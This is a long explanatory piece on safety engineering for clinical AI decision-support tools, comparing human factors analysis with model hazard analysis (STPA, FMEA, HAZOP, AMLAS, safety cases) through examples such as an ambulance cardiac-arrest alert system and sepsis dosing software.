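System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a systematic way to derive design requirements from potential harms. Analysts treat both people and software as controllers and look for actions by either that could be unsafe. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to software that classifies a medical image and explains its answer to a clinician, who makes the diagnosis. The analysis covers only the interaction between the clinician and the software, not poor data, faulty algorithms or the imaging equipment.

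They began with four losses to prevent: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, loss of the clinician's trust, and unreliable diagnoses. They then identified five hazards:

- The clinician relies too heavily on the software.
- The clinician is biased against its advice.
- Its explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
- Communication between clinician and software breaks down.
- The clinician's understanding does not match the software's output.

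Each hazard has a matching constraint, which is roughly its opposite.

The researchers next drew a diagram of who controls what. It contains five control actions: the software gives a diagnosis, the clinician asks for clarification, the software explains, the clinician verifies the diagnosis, and the clinician makes the final decision. For each action, the researchers asked whether harm could follow if the controller didn't take it, took it wrongly or at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. They identified 12 unsafe control actions. They then asked how each could happen and found 22 loss scenarios, which they grouped under algorithms, system resources, interface design and clinicians' trust.

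Hagiwara and colleagues focused on interface design and trust, and condensed their results into six guidelines. Designers should make explanations clear, show the system's status and reliability, explain further on request, encourage appropriate trust, reveal conflicts between explanations, and limit mental effort. The researchers also built a working prototype interface that follows the guidelines.

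One unsafe action, which they number UCA-11, can be followed from the harm to the screen:

| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Losses | Harm to the patient, wrong or late treatment, loss of trust |
| Hazard | The clinician relies too heavily on the software |
| Constraint | The clinician must not rely too heavily on the software |
| Unsafe control action | The clinician accepts a diagnosis without checking the reasoning or considering alternatives |
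| Possible cause | The screen gives no indication of how reliable the output is |
| Guideline | Promote calibrated trust and reflective decision-making |
| Screen elements | Prompts to reflect, reminders to verify |

Anyone who later asks why the prompt is there can trace it back to a possible injury. The constraint is the weakest step in that trace, because an engineer cannot build "must not rely too heavily". It doesn't define how much reliance is too much, and it governs the clinician's behaviour, which the engineer does not control. Another constraint is that clinicians must avoid bias against the software, so together the two require the right amount of reliance without defining it. An engineer can build the prompt, but nobody can tell whether it satisfies the first constraint, and a hurried clinician may click it away.

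The team could replace the constraint with two requirements, one for the design and one for the result. For example, the design requirement might be that the interface has clinicians mark the features that support a diagnosis of melanoma before they sign it off. The result requirement might be that, in a simulation with planted errors, clinicians accept at most 20 percent of the wrong diagnoses and at least 90 percent of the right ones. These percentages are invented, but using both limits stops a design from passing because its users accept everything or reject everything.

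### What the 40 images showed

Hagiwara and colleagues evaluated one feature of the prototype, a score for how well different explanations of the same output agree. The idea is that disagreement may warn the clinician that the model's reasoning is unclear. They tested the score with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on 40 images of moles and melanomas, but did not test the prototype with clinicians.

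Two of the explanation methods mark the parts of an image that influenced the model. The researchers measured agreement as the area that both methods marked, divided by the area that at least one marked. The average score was 0.13, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical areas). Two other methods, which rank medical concepts by their importance to the output, agreed more, with an average similarity of 0.70.

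The researchers treated an agreement score of 0.4 or less as low, which should prompt extra checking. But scores for the marked areas averaged 0.13 with a variance of only 0.01, so at least four in five images must have scored below 0.4. A warning based on that threshold would appear on most images, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. In the paper's example of a warning that works, the software confidently classified an unusual mole as melanoma, and the agreement score was 0.363. The researchers call that score relatively low, although it is well above their average.

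The evaluation also did not compare the scores with the accuracy of the diagnoses. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can agree on a wrong answer and disagree about a correct one. The study is therefore a good example of how to trace a design feature to a hazard, but it provides little evidence that the feature controls the hazard.

### Explanations as a design measure

Explanations are often the first remedy designers suggest when users trust a system too much or too little. *To explain or not to explain?* considers what explanations might do for the Copenhagen dispatchers. A technique called LIME could estimate which words in a call had most influenced an alert, and the screen could highlight them. A dispatcher might then notice a phrase they had dismissed earlier, or see that the software had reacted to something irrelevant.

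The paper goes further, arguing that without a validated explanation, the tool does not really support a decision, because the dispatcher can only comply or refuse. This seems too strong, since the dispatcher has the caller on the line and an unexplained alert can still prompt another question. But a highlighted phrase could help them choose a better question.

Explanations have risks too. LIME approximates the model, so it may misrepresent how the model handled a particular call, and users may mistake a correlation for a cause. *To explain or not to explain?* cites evidence that people can become worse at spotting a model's errors when they see how it works. This may be because they have too much to read, and dispatchers have very little time to read when a patient is dying.

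Preferences are a poor guide to which explanation works. Seelam and colleagues showed perfusionists three formats: a decision tree, a table of probabilities, and a description of how the case would have to differ for another action to be right. Participants preferred the tree, and one said it allowed them to construct their own decision. The study did not measure whether the tree led to better decisions.

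A requirement to "provide an explanation" is therefore too vague. The team should specify the explanation's purpose and test whether the explanation achieves it. For the call handler, the purpose might be to help them choose the next question within a few seconds.

### Requirements for the call handler's tool

The same method turns the findings about call handlers into requirements for four parts of the work system. The table's findings come from the Copenhagen studies and the plans for Wales, except the one about blame, which is an assumption to check in interviews. The requirements and tests are examples.

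| Part | Finding | Hazard | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fewer than one in five alerts was correct | Handlers dismiss a true alert out of habit | At least half of alerts are correct at the service's own rate of arrests | Run the model on several months of unselected calls |
| Model | Few arrest calls are in Welsh | The software misunderstands a call and stays silent | The software reports when it cannot follow a call | Play it acted calls in Welsh and in strong accents |
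| Interface | Alerts gave no reason | The handler cannot check an alert in time | The alert shows the words that contributed most to it | Ask handlers in simulated calls what they would ask next, and time them |
| Training | Dispatchers dropped questions when callers reported breathing | The handler accepts gasping as normal breathing | Every handler practises calls with gasping patients before using the tool | Observe simulated calls with and without an alert |
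| Organisation | Many recognised arrests went without resuscitation instructions | The alert comes early but compressions do not | The protocol puts resuscitation instructions directly after recognition, with reasons recorded for exceptions | Audit calls each month |
| Organisation | Handlers may fear blame for overriding an alert | Handlers follow alerts that they believe are wrong | A written policy protects handlers who follow the protocol and disagree with the tool | Ask handlers what the policy is, and review past cases |

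Several findings in the table could be assigned to the wrong part of the system. A developer might try to solve the gasping problem with a louder alert, but a handler who believes the caller would still dismiss it. Training cannot compensate for a model that is wrong four times out of five. Asking handlers to concentrate on every alert only makes them responsible for the developer's problem.

Organisational requirements are easy to leave out because no engineer is responsible for them. The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) lists recommendations from ECRI, a patient safety organisation. They include defining roles and responsibilities, assessing how a tool will fit into clinical work, and encouraging staff to raise concerns, which managers investigate. These are aims, but a hospital can turn the last one into a requirement by naming the person who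 receives concerns and setting a deadline for the reply.

### How specific does the model have to be?

The table asks for half of all alerts to be correct. That target is an assumption, chosen to illustrate the method, and no study has established that handlers start to trust alerts at that point. The specificity that a target demands follows from the definition of positive predictive value. If t is the target and p is the share of calls that are arrests, then:

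required specificity = 1 − sensitivity × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − t) / t]

In Copenhagen, p / (1 − p) was 1,110 / 167,939, or about 0.0066. With the model's sensitivity of 85.0 percent and a target of one-half, this gives:

1 − 0.850 × 0.0066 × 1 ≈ 0.994, or 99.4 percent

The gap of two percentage points from the measured 97.4 percent looks small, but to close it, the developer would have to cut false alerts from about 4,370 to about 940, a reduction of more than three-quarters. Other targets give different answers at the same sensitivity:

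| Share of alerts that must be correct | Required specificity |
|---|---|
| One in four | 98.3% |
| One in three | 98.9% |
| One in two | 99.4% |
| Three in four | 99.8% |

The specificity the model needs also depends on the setting. If arrests were half as common in another service's calls, the model would need a specificity of about 99.7 percent to reach the one-half target. The requirement therefore refers to the service's own rate of arrests.

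The developer could reduce false alerts by raising the threshold at which an alert appears, but the software would then miss more arrests. The trial used one threshold, so its results don't show how many more. Each percentage point of sensitivity lost would mean about 11 more missed arrests among the 1,110. If sensitivity fell to the dispatchers' own rate of 77.5 percent, the software would miss about 83 more, and would help only if it caught arrests that the dispatcher had missed.

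The team therefore has to set a minimum sensitivity alongside the target for correct alerts. Developers can use recorded calls to look for a threshold that meets both, and Sujan and colleagues cite a Swedish study that examined several thresholds this way. If no threshold meets both, the developer has to improve the model or the team has to change the alert. One option is to show a small coloured mark for a moderate suspicion and a conspicuous alert for a strong one. This would preserve some early warnings without interrupting the handler each time, but the handler would have another signal to interpret.

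### ASSIST, the Welsh ambulance project

ASSIST set out to take the Copenhagen software through much of this process for the Welsh ambulance service. Under the protocol by Sujan and colleagues, the team would first analyse the hazards and derive safety requirements for the clinical service as a whole, then refine these into requirements for the machine learning model and the user interface. Finally, it would test the system in a simulated control room and measure how quickly handlers recognised an arrest and acted on it, their workload, and their experience of using the tool.

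Starting with the service is a strength of this plan, because a requirement such as "callers receive resuscitation instructions without delay" applies whether the delay comes from the model, the screen or the handler. The team can then decide where to deal with it. The team also planned to examine how the developer had chosen its data and who had built the model. Two of the protocol's authors worked for Corti, the company that makes the software. This gave the project access to information that outsiders rarely get, but the company also had an interest in the result.

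The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the team had interviewed staff, completed the requirements for the clinical service and started the safety case, but had not yet adapted or tested the technology. The page seems to date from before 2022. The university's later *More than research* states that the Welsh service had not yet deployed the software. Neither page gives any requirements for the model or interface, or any test results. The public record therefore supports the first step of the plan but doesn't show whether the refinement worked.

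Part of the difficulty lay outside the design. *More than research* reports that the existing arrangements for sharing patient data were insufficient for practical deployment. Nigel Rees, the ambulance service's head of research, still regards the project as a success because it exposed this gap and brought together people who could work on it. The lesson for another service is to treat lawful access to call data as a requirement from the start, with a named owner, because without it the tool can't be trained on Welsh calls or monitored in use.

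### Starting from a ready-made list or from the users

A team can take some requirements from existing work instead of deriving them all from its own hazard analysis. Kirwan, who works at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, compiled 165 requirements for aviation tools that use AI, 51 of which also appear in EASA's guidance. They cover eight areas: user involvement in design, roles, shared understanding, communication, teamwork, failures, training and organisational readiness. Kirwan also indicates when each area matters most. For example, designers should settle roles in the earliest concept, but most training requirements have to wait until the design is stable.

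The requirements are written as questions, such as whether a person can reject a task that the AI assigns. Kirwan chose this form because the list is meant to help designers rather than certify products, because nobody yet knows the best solution to many of the problems, and because questions may encourage more creative answers. The design team answers each one "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and gives its reasons.

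Kirwan applied the list to three prototypes, usually in a one-day session with the design team. One prototype helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock by directing their attention to the right instruments. Its session raised 27 issues for the designers to consider and led to changes, including in how the display shows whether the support is on. The design teams found the exercise useful, but Kirwan did not compare it with another method or measure whether the revised tools were safer.

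A question is also easier to satisfy than a requirement with a pass mark. One question on the list is whether users trust the AI without trusting it too much and have learned to recognise its malfunctions. The recorded answer is yes, but according to the notes, users were cautious because they knew the tools were prototypes, and nobody had taught them to recognise malfunctions. A team that uses the list should split such questions and write a test for each part.

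In the perfusion study, Seelam and colleagues started with the users instead. They worked with eight perfusionists in three phases, with some people taking part in more than one. Six described their work in interviews, four commented on rough sketches of a screen, and five tried an interactive prototype. The participants blamed fatigue for most errors in surgery and described long periods of watching several monitors while alarms and conversations competed for their attention.

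Based on these findings, the prototype combines events from the surgical, anaesthetic, nursing and perfusion teams in one feed, colour-coded by team. The designers placed this feed next to the vital signs monitor, where most perfusionists were used to looking. Participants also objected to advice that required a response, so the study recommends optional suggestions that leave the perfusionist in control. The researchers changed a button's label from "Different action" to "Alternative action" after participants found the original confusing.

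In the final phase, participants completed 84 percent of 15 set tasks without help. They had the most trouble filtering the event feed and switching between the surgery and review modes. These results are useful evidence about the screen, but the participants were unpaid volunteers who may have been unusually interested in AI, and they used an iPad away from the operating room. The test also involved no model, because clinical experts had written the advice in advance.

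Starting with users revealed details, such as where people look during surgery, that the diagnosis study could not have found without clinicians. But the perfusion study did not trace its design choices to hazards or test how participants responded to wrong advice. Before a hospital used such a tool, the developers would have to recheck the prototype and ask, for each suggestion on the screen, how a tired perfusionist would notice if it was wrong.

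## How does it differ from a hazard analysis of the model?

A human factors analysis can help a tired perfusionist notice a wrong suggestion, but it does little to explain why the software produced it. To explain that, a team needs a hazard analysis of the model, which looks for ways the model's data, outputs or software can fail and contribute to harm. Safety engineers had methods for this long before machine learning.

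### How engineers look for failures

The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, lists the common techniques. They differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with the parts of the system and lists how each can fail, what could cause the failure, what would happen to the whole system and how anyone would detect it. Some teams also rank the failures by severity and likelihood. Suppose one part of the call handler's software turns speech into text. If it transcribes "gasping" as "asking", the model receives a harmless sentence and no alert appears. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident, such as an untreated cardiac arrest, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

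A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with what the system should do. A group takes each function and uses a fixed list of guidewords to think of deviations from it. These five guidewords come from the IET's list, and the deviations and causes are examples.

| Guideword | Deviation in the cardiac arrest alert | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | No alert appears during an arrest | The server is down |
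| Too late | The alert appears after the handler has recognised the arrest | The threshold is too high |
| Part of | The software analyses only the handler's half of the call | The caller's audio channel drops out |
| As well as | The alert also appears on a colleague's screen | The software confuses two workstations |
| Other than | The alert appears for a patient who has fainted | The training data included few faints |

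Guidewords prompt people to consider deviations, but the group has to supply the causes. An engineer who has never trained a model may not think of the last cause in the table, so the IET suggests inviting a data scientist. The IET also lists failures that are typical of AI, including inaccurate predictions, unfairness between groups, and distribution shift, in which live data come to differ from the training data. It warns that accidents can also arise from interactions between parts, and that a formal analysis may miss them.

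### AMLAS and the requirements it needs

Machine learning needs extra checks because developers do not write the model's rules. They choose data and a training method, and the model's behaviour results from the training. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a University of York method for building a safety case around this process. Teams have also used it for decision-support tools.

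The original *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate them with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Allocates system safety requirements to the machine learning component | Detect the sign in 95% of video frames when it is within 80 metres |
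| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measures of performance and robustness | Score at least 0.90 for finding and locating signs, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Remove German signs that do not appear on British roads |
| 4. Learning | Trains models and chooses one | Pick the best balance between missed signs and false detections |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that played no part in its development | Add difficult images, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light |
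| 6. Deployment | Checks the model in the real system and plans how to monitor it | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

The stages link a road hazard to particular images in a data set, which is AMLAS's main strength. But the team has to supply the system safety requirements, and the safety case includes the explicit assumption that a separate process has identified them correctly. Someone has to decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable, and Paterson and colleagues suggest a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The team then has to consider how many signs the car will pass, how many frames will show each sign and how quickly the car can brake.

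A figure for the model means little without this information. Another requirement in the example limits false detections to less than 1 percent of frames. At an assumed 30 frames a second, the model could still report up to 18 non-existent signs a minute. The limit makes sense only if other software combines several frames before the car brakes.

Borg and colleagues reached a similar view when they independently applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), they call the interplay with the rest of the safety engineering "fundamental". If the team overlooks a hazard before the first stage, the model can pass every later test and still be unsafe. For a decision-support tool, an overlooked hazard may well involve how people use the output, and a human factors analysis is one way to find it.

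### The two analyses side by side

| | Hazard analysis of the model | Human factors analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object studied | Data, model, software and hardware | People, tasks, equipment, surroundings and organisation |
| Question asked | How could the output be wrong, late or missing, and what harm could follow? | How do people make the decision now, and how would the tool change that? |
| What counts as failure | A part does not meet its requirement | The person and the tool decide badly together, even if every part meets its requirement |
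| Evidence | Test results, data checks, fault records | Observation, interviews, recordings of real work, simulations with users |
| Participants | Safety engineers, data scientists, developers, an expert in the field | Human factors specialists, users, managers, other people affected |
| Output | Failure modes, and requirements for the data, model and software | Descriptions of the work, likely errors, and requirements for the interface, training and organisation |
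| Blind spot | How people respond to the output, especially over months of use | Why the model makes errors, and whether its published error rates are right |

The IET recognises that the two analyses differ in what counts as failure. It notes in its guidance that a system can meet its specified safety requirements and still behave badly in use because of how people interact with it.

### One false alert, analysed twice

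Suppose a caller says that her father has collapsed and isn't answering her. He has fainted and is breathing normally, but the software shows the call handler a cardiac arrest alert.

In a hazard analysis of the model, the team records this under "other than". The hazard is that an ambulance goes to someone who does not need it and is unavailable for someone who does. The team looks for the cause and finds that the training recordings included few faints. They set a limit on the false-alert rate, add recordings of faints, retrain the model and test it on several months of unselected calls. If the false-alert rate falls below the limit, they can close the finding.

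In a human factors analysis, the team looks at what the handler does next. The alert appears while the handler is asking about the father's breathing. They ask again, learn that he is breathing normally and ignore the alert, so this call ends well. But the handler has now seen another wrong alert, and when the next alert appears, for a patient who is gasping, they may believe the caller who says the patient is breathing. Here the hazard is a missed arrest in a later call, and the remedies include a quicker way to check breathing and feedback on which past alerts were right.

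The same false alert therefore contributes to an unnecessary dispatch in one analysis and to an untreated arrest in the other. This affects where the team sets the alert threshold, because it can tolerate fewer false alerts if they also lead handlers to dismiss true ones. The Copenhagen trial did not measure this effect, so nobody knows how much lower the limit on false alerts should be.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a real requirement for false alerts, from a satellite system that detects wildfires. The hazard is that firefighters go to a fire that does not exist and cannot respond to a real one. The requirement allows no more false alerts than the existing service produces, which averages 52 a month. A monthly count is a better unit than specificity because it is closer to what the people on duty experience. The Copenhagen software produced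 about 270 false alerts a month, though the trial hid about half of all alerts.

The comparison with the existing service is sensible, but it assumes that people cope well with 52 false alerts a month. The published requirement does not cover whether fire services respond more slowly after a run of false alerts. An analyst could find out by interviewing duty officers and comparing their response times after true and false alerts.

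### Three methods on one pump

The SAM project (2022), part of a University of York research programme, applied three methods to the use of autonomous infusion pumps in intensive care, the same technology as the insulin pump described earlier. According to the university, the project focused on the clinical system rather than the technology. The researchers used four scenarios with different levels of automation to explore how people saw the risks, the handover of control and the investigation of accidents.

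They used FRAM to map the work, SHERPA to look for errors in each step, and an NHS Digital approach called SMART for a bow-tie hazard analysis. A bow-tie diagram has a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst adds controls on the left to prevent the event and on the right to limit the harm.

| Method | Typical finding | Possible design response (illustration) |
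|---|---|---|
| FRAM | Why nurses sometimes start a drug before a doctor writes the prescription | Let treatment start in an emergency and remind the doctor afterwards |
| SHERPA | A label on the wrong syringe | Have the nurse scan the syringe when loading the pump |
| Bow-tie | A pump that wrongly assumes authority to act | Require a nurse to confirm the handover, and cap the dose in case this fails |

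The behavior that the FRAM analysis found is not necessarily a failure, because nurses can have good reasons for it, such as an emergency. An engineer who treated each case as a deviation might design a pump that meets its specification but delays urgent treatment.

The syringe error involves no fault in the pump's algorithm. The pump could calculate the right rate for the drug on the label and deliver a different drug. A team that examined only the model would probably miss this. SHERPA is well suited to finding it because the error occurs in a specific step that a nurse has to carry out.

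The bow-tie finding connects the two kinds of analysis, because the cause might be a software fault or a nurse's misunderstanding about whether the nurse or the pump is in control. The diagram can show both causes and the controls for each, but it doesn't describe the work in enough detail to show why a nurse might misunderstand.

SAM shows that the methods can complement one another, but it doesn't establish which is best. If different analysts use different methods, differences in their experience may explain the different findings. If the same analysts use all three, what they learn from the first method will influence how they use the others. A fair comparison would need several teams for each method, working separately on the same tool. The pump was autonomous, so the finding about authority would not apply directly to a tool that only advises.

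### Where the distinction blurs

An engineer can add "the handler ignores the alert" to an FMEA, and many hazard analyses include such use errors. AMLAS also allows for people to some extent, since Paterson and colleagues list variation among the people involved as a condition that a model may have to handle. STPA treats both people and software as controllers. So the methods can't be sorted neatly into human and technical ones.

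Hagiwara and colleagues compared how explicitly several methods represent the interaction between people and AI. They rated AMLAS as minimal, HAZOP and SMART as moderate, and STPA as explicit. These ratings are their own judgement, in a paper that argues for STPA, and they did not test the methods on the same tool. Choosing STPA also doesn't guarantee a complete analysis, since their study left out poor data and faulty algorithms.

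A human factors analysis differs from a hazard analysis mainly in focus and depth. An FMEA entry for an ignored alert records that the problem could happen. To learn why handlers ignore alerts, how often they do it and what would help, somebody has to watch them work and talk to them. A project can involve people without studying their work in this way.

In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects from the York programme. One project trained a neural network to predict how quickly a driver would take back control of a car, included users in the evaluation, and called its framework human-centred. Preston and colleagues disagreed, because they reserve that term for work that considers how the technology fits into the wider system. Another project, on fruit-picking robots, gave each hazard a severity score, but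 the reviewers could not tell whether it had considered the whole system.

Preston and colleagues conclude that only ASSIST, the Welsh ambulance project, applied a method to understand the wider work system. That count seems too strict, because SAM, also among the 22 projects, used FRAM to map work in intensive care, and a project on self-driving vehicles used both FRAM and STPA. The review was also retrospective and did not show that any project had missed a particular hazard. Still, it suggests that teams often consult users without studying their work.

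Human factors analysts can be just as narrow if they take the model's error rates as given. An analyst may spend weeks studying how handlers respond to a tool with a sensitivity of 85 percent without checking whether it will be that sensitive in the new service. Preston and colleagues cite a study of skin lesions in which AI was more accurate than clinicians on images similar to its training data, but did much worse on other images. Finding this out in advance required testing the model on different images, because observing clinicians would not have revealed it.

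A wrong error rate can also undermine a simulation. Suppose researchers plant one wrong recommendation in every 20, but the tool is wrong once in every five in practice. Participants will have had little reason to become suspicious, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how real users behave.

### What each analysis has to pass to the other

Besides the model's average accuracy, the technical team has to tell the human factors team which cases the model gets wrong, how many alerts will be correct at the service's own rate of arrests, and whether users can see that the software has failed. In return, the human factors team can tell the technical team how much time users have, what they already know, which errors they are unlikely to catch, and what conditions the test data should include.

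The chance of missing an arrest shows why neither team can estimate the risk alone. For calls in which the patient is in cardiac arrest:

P(missed) = P(no alert) × P(handler misses it, given no alert) + P(alert) × P(handler misses it, given an alert)

Technical tests provide the probability of an alert. The two probabilities about the handler have to come from studies of people using the tool. A tempting shortcut is to treat the handler and the software as independent safeguards and multiply their separate rates. In Copenhagen, the software missed 15 percent of arrests in the calls it processed and dispatchers missed 22.5 percent, which would give:

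0.15 × 0.225 ≈ 3.4 percent missed by both

This assumes that handlers act on every true alert and that the software's silence makes no difference to them. It also assumes that the two do not tend to miss the same calls. But dispatchers in the trial failed to recognise 6.9 percent of arrests even with an alert on the screen. Suppose that handlers also miss 40 percent of arrests when no alert appears, because these calls are harder and the silence reassures them. The 40 percent is invented, but the result shows how much the assumptions matter:

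0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.069 ≈ 11.9 percent

The estimate is more than three times as high, although the model is the same. A fault tree that uses the lower figure would make the system look much safer than it is.

Knowledge about the work can also change how developers train a model. Habli and colleagues describe software that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. The original model recommended a large change in 35 percent of 2,160 decisions, whereas clinicians had made one in 3 percent of the same decisions. The developers gave the model information about changes in dose and added a penalty to its training:

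penalty = λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the difference between the recommended dose and the previous one, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. A change of up to 0.75 has no penalty, and a change of 1.00 has a penalty of 0.25λ. The developers set λ to control how strongly the penalty affects training. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8 percent of decisions.

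This is a clear example of a clinical hazard leading to a specific change in a model. The developers compared recommendations on past cases, so their results do not show that patients would do better. They also did not test which recommendations clinicians would follow. A doctor might reject a sudden jump but accept several smaller changes that are wrong for the patient, and the penalty does not discourage those smaller changes. A human factors study could show which errors are hard to notice, so the developers could concentrate on them.

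Paterson and colleagues report that when another team applied AMLAS to AI Clinician, a sepsis tool, the main difficulty was deciding what the safety case should cover and what the model had to achieve. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together. Preston and colleagues think the project could still have considered the wider work system at several stages.

The exchange has to continue after launch. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Once it was in use, the team discovered a hazard they had not identified during design. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the accompanying map. This would count as a correct classification, yet a doctor who relied on the map might underestimate the cancer. The discovery led the team to reassess their original hazard analysis.

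A shared list of assumptions would make such discoveries easier to act on. The 2025 version of AMLAS makes recording assumptions about deployment a separate activity. A human factors team also keeps a list, which it can combine with the technical team's. If the ambulance service changes its telephone system, for example, the technical team can check the audio while the human factors team checks whether handlers still see the alert in time.

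### Putting both in one safety case

The Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument by Habli and colleagues is a structure for combining the evidence. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means connecting the social, ethical and technical arguments, and "grounded" means using established safety practice. The argument has three main levels, shown here with invented examples for the call handler's tool.

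| Level | Claim | Human factors evidence | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits and risks are fairly distributed | Interviews with Welsh-speaking callers | Error rates for calls in Welsh and English |
| System | Handlers can use the tool safely, including when it fails | Observations and simulated calls | Tests of how the system detects and reports failures |
| Model | The model meets the safety requirements allocated to it | A description of the conditions that the test calls should cover | Results on unselected calls |

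At the system level, the team has to describe the setting where the tool will operate. Habli and colleagues give the FRAM map of intensive-care infusions as an example. The team then identifies hazards there and derives requirements, some of which become the input to AMLAS at the model level. If a later simulation shows that handlers dismiss too many true alerts, the claim about the system fails even though the claim about the model still holds. The team can trace the problem back and decide whether to change the model, the screen or the training.

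Tools based on large language models need a further argument. Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and a single accuracy score is not enough for a language model because it can produce so many kinds of output. The BIG argument has a separate part for general-purpose models, whose evidence includes independent audits and attempts to make the model misbehave. Habli and colleagues say research on such arguments is still at an early stage.

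Teams that share a common structure can still disagree about priorities. The IET, which treats hazard analysis and human factors as two of ten pillars of an assurance case, warns that the pillars may impose conflicting constraints. For example, a technical team might want to show a warning whenever the model is uncertain, while the human factors team wants fewer interruptions. The safety case should record what the teams decided and why, so that a reviewer can challenge the decision.

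The BIG argument as a whole is also largely untested. Habli and colleagues illustrate its parts with different systems, including a dressing robot, an infusion process, a satellite and a sepsis model, rather than applying every level to one tool. They call for case studies and acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work. They also cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which highlighted the danger of treating a safety case as a paper exercise.

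Preston and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the BIG argument, want a human-centred assurance framework that specifies the processes and evidence needed to show that people and technology work together safely. It would have to fit with AMLAS and with SACE, York's guidance for whole autonomous systems. For now, a team can follow a detailed set of stages for its claims about the model, but has to decide for itself how much observation and simulation it needs to support its claims about people.

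## How are the design and the analysis tested?

A team that has to decide how much testing its claims about people need can begin with cheap tests and move to realistic ones as the design settles. Changing a paper sketch takes minutes, while changing installed software can take months. For the call handler's tool, the tests might run in this order:

| Test | What the team does | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
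|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | Takes handlers through the task on paper | Missing steps, wrong assumptions | Whether people do what they say |
| Early prototype test | Watches a few handlers try a rough screen | Confusing labels, useless features | Behaviour under pressure |
| Simulation with wrong advice | Plays acted calls with some false and missing alerts | Whether handlers catch the tool's mistakes | The effects of months of use |
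| Final validation | Tests the finished tool with representative handlers | Serious errors that remain | Rare errors |
| Silent running | Lets the software analyse live calls but hides its alerts | False alerts per shift, missed arrests, downtime | How handlers respond |
| Small live evaluation | Gives the tool to a few handlers and observes closely | Workarounds, effects on other tasks | Whether patients do better |
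| Controlled trial | Compares calls with and without the tool at random | Whether decisions or outcomes improve | Often, why |

The team can start one test before finishing another. Silent running, for instance, needs no users, so it can begin while designers are still working on the screen.

From the first simulation onwards, the team should take the same measures each time so that it can compare the results:

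- decision quality, counted separately for cases in which the tool is right, wrong or silent
- time to the decision, and to the action that helps the patient
- workload, for example with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration
- overrides, with the user's reason and whether the override was right
- recovery, meaning the share of wrong decisions that someone corrects in time

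### Walkthroughs and early prototypes

At each step of a walkthrough, the analyst asks two or three handlers what they would see, what they would do and how they would know it had worked. At least one of the calls should take place during a server failure. Handlers do not always predict their own behaviour well, and someone who insists that they would always ask again about breathing may not do so at four in the morning.

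*Nudging Health Care Providers' Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* describes an early prototype test of a tool for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Six emergency clinicians thought aloud as they worked through written cases on a realistic mock-up. The developers then revised the layout, wording and colours. They also dropped several features designed to steer doctors' choices, keeping only two. One dropped feature was meant to improve reasoning about probability, but the feedback was that clinicians would not take the time to use it.

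Six people are enough to find common problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A prototype test with six participants has an 88 percent chance of revealing a problem at least once if it affects 30 percent of users, but only a 26 percent chance if it affects 5 percent. A test that reveals no problems is therefore weak evidence that rare errors are absent, and the team has to look for those in other ways, such as by deliberately provoking them.

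### Simulation with deliberately wrong advice

To test whether people catch bad advice, a study has to give them some. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, gave doctors both good and bad advice in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. The researchers wrote the advice themselves rather than taking it from AI Clinician, the sepsis tool some of them had worked on.

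Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. A mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart stood in for the patient, and an experimenter played the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation and then chose again. They also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports 93 percent agreement with the "safe" and "unsafe" labels when other doctors tried the cases beforehand.

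| Result | After safe advice (152 trials) | After unsafe advice (76 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wants a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average number of times the doctor's gaze rested on the AI screen | 700 | 960 |

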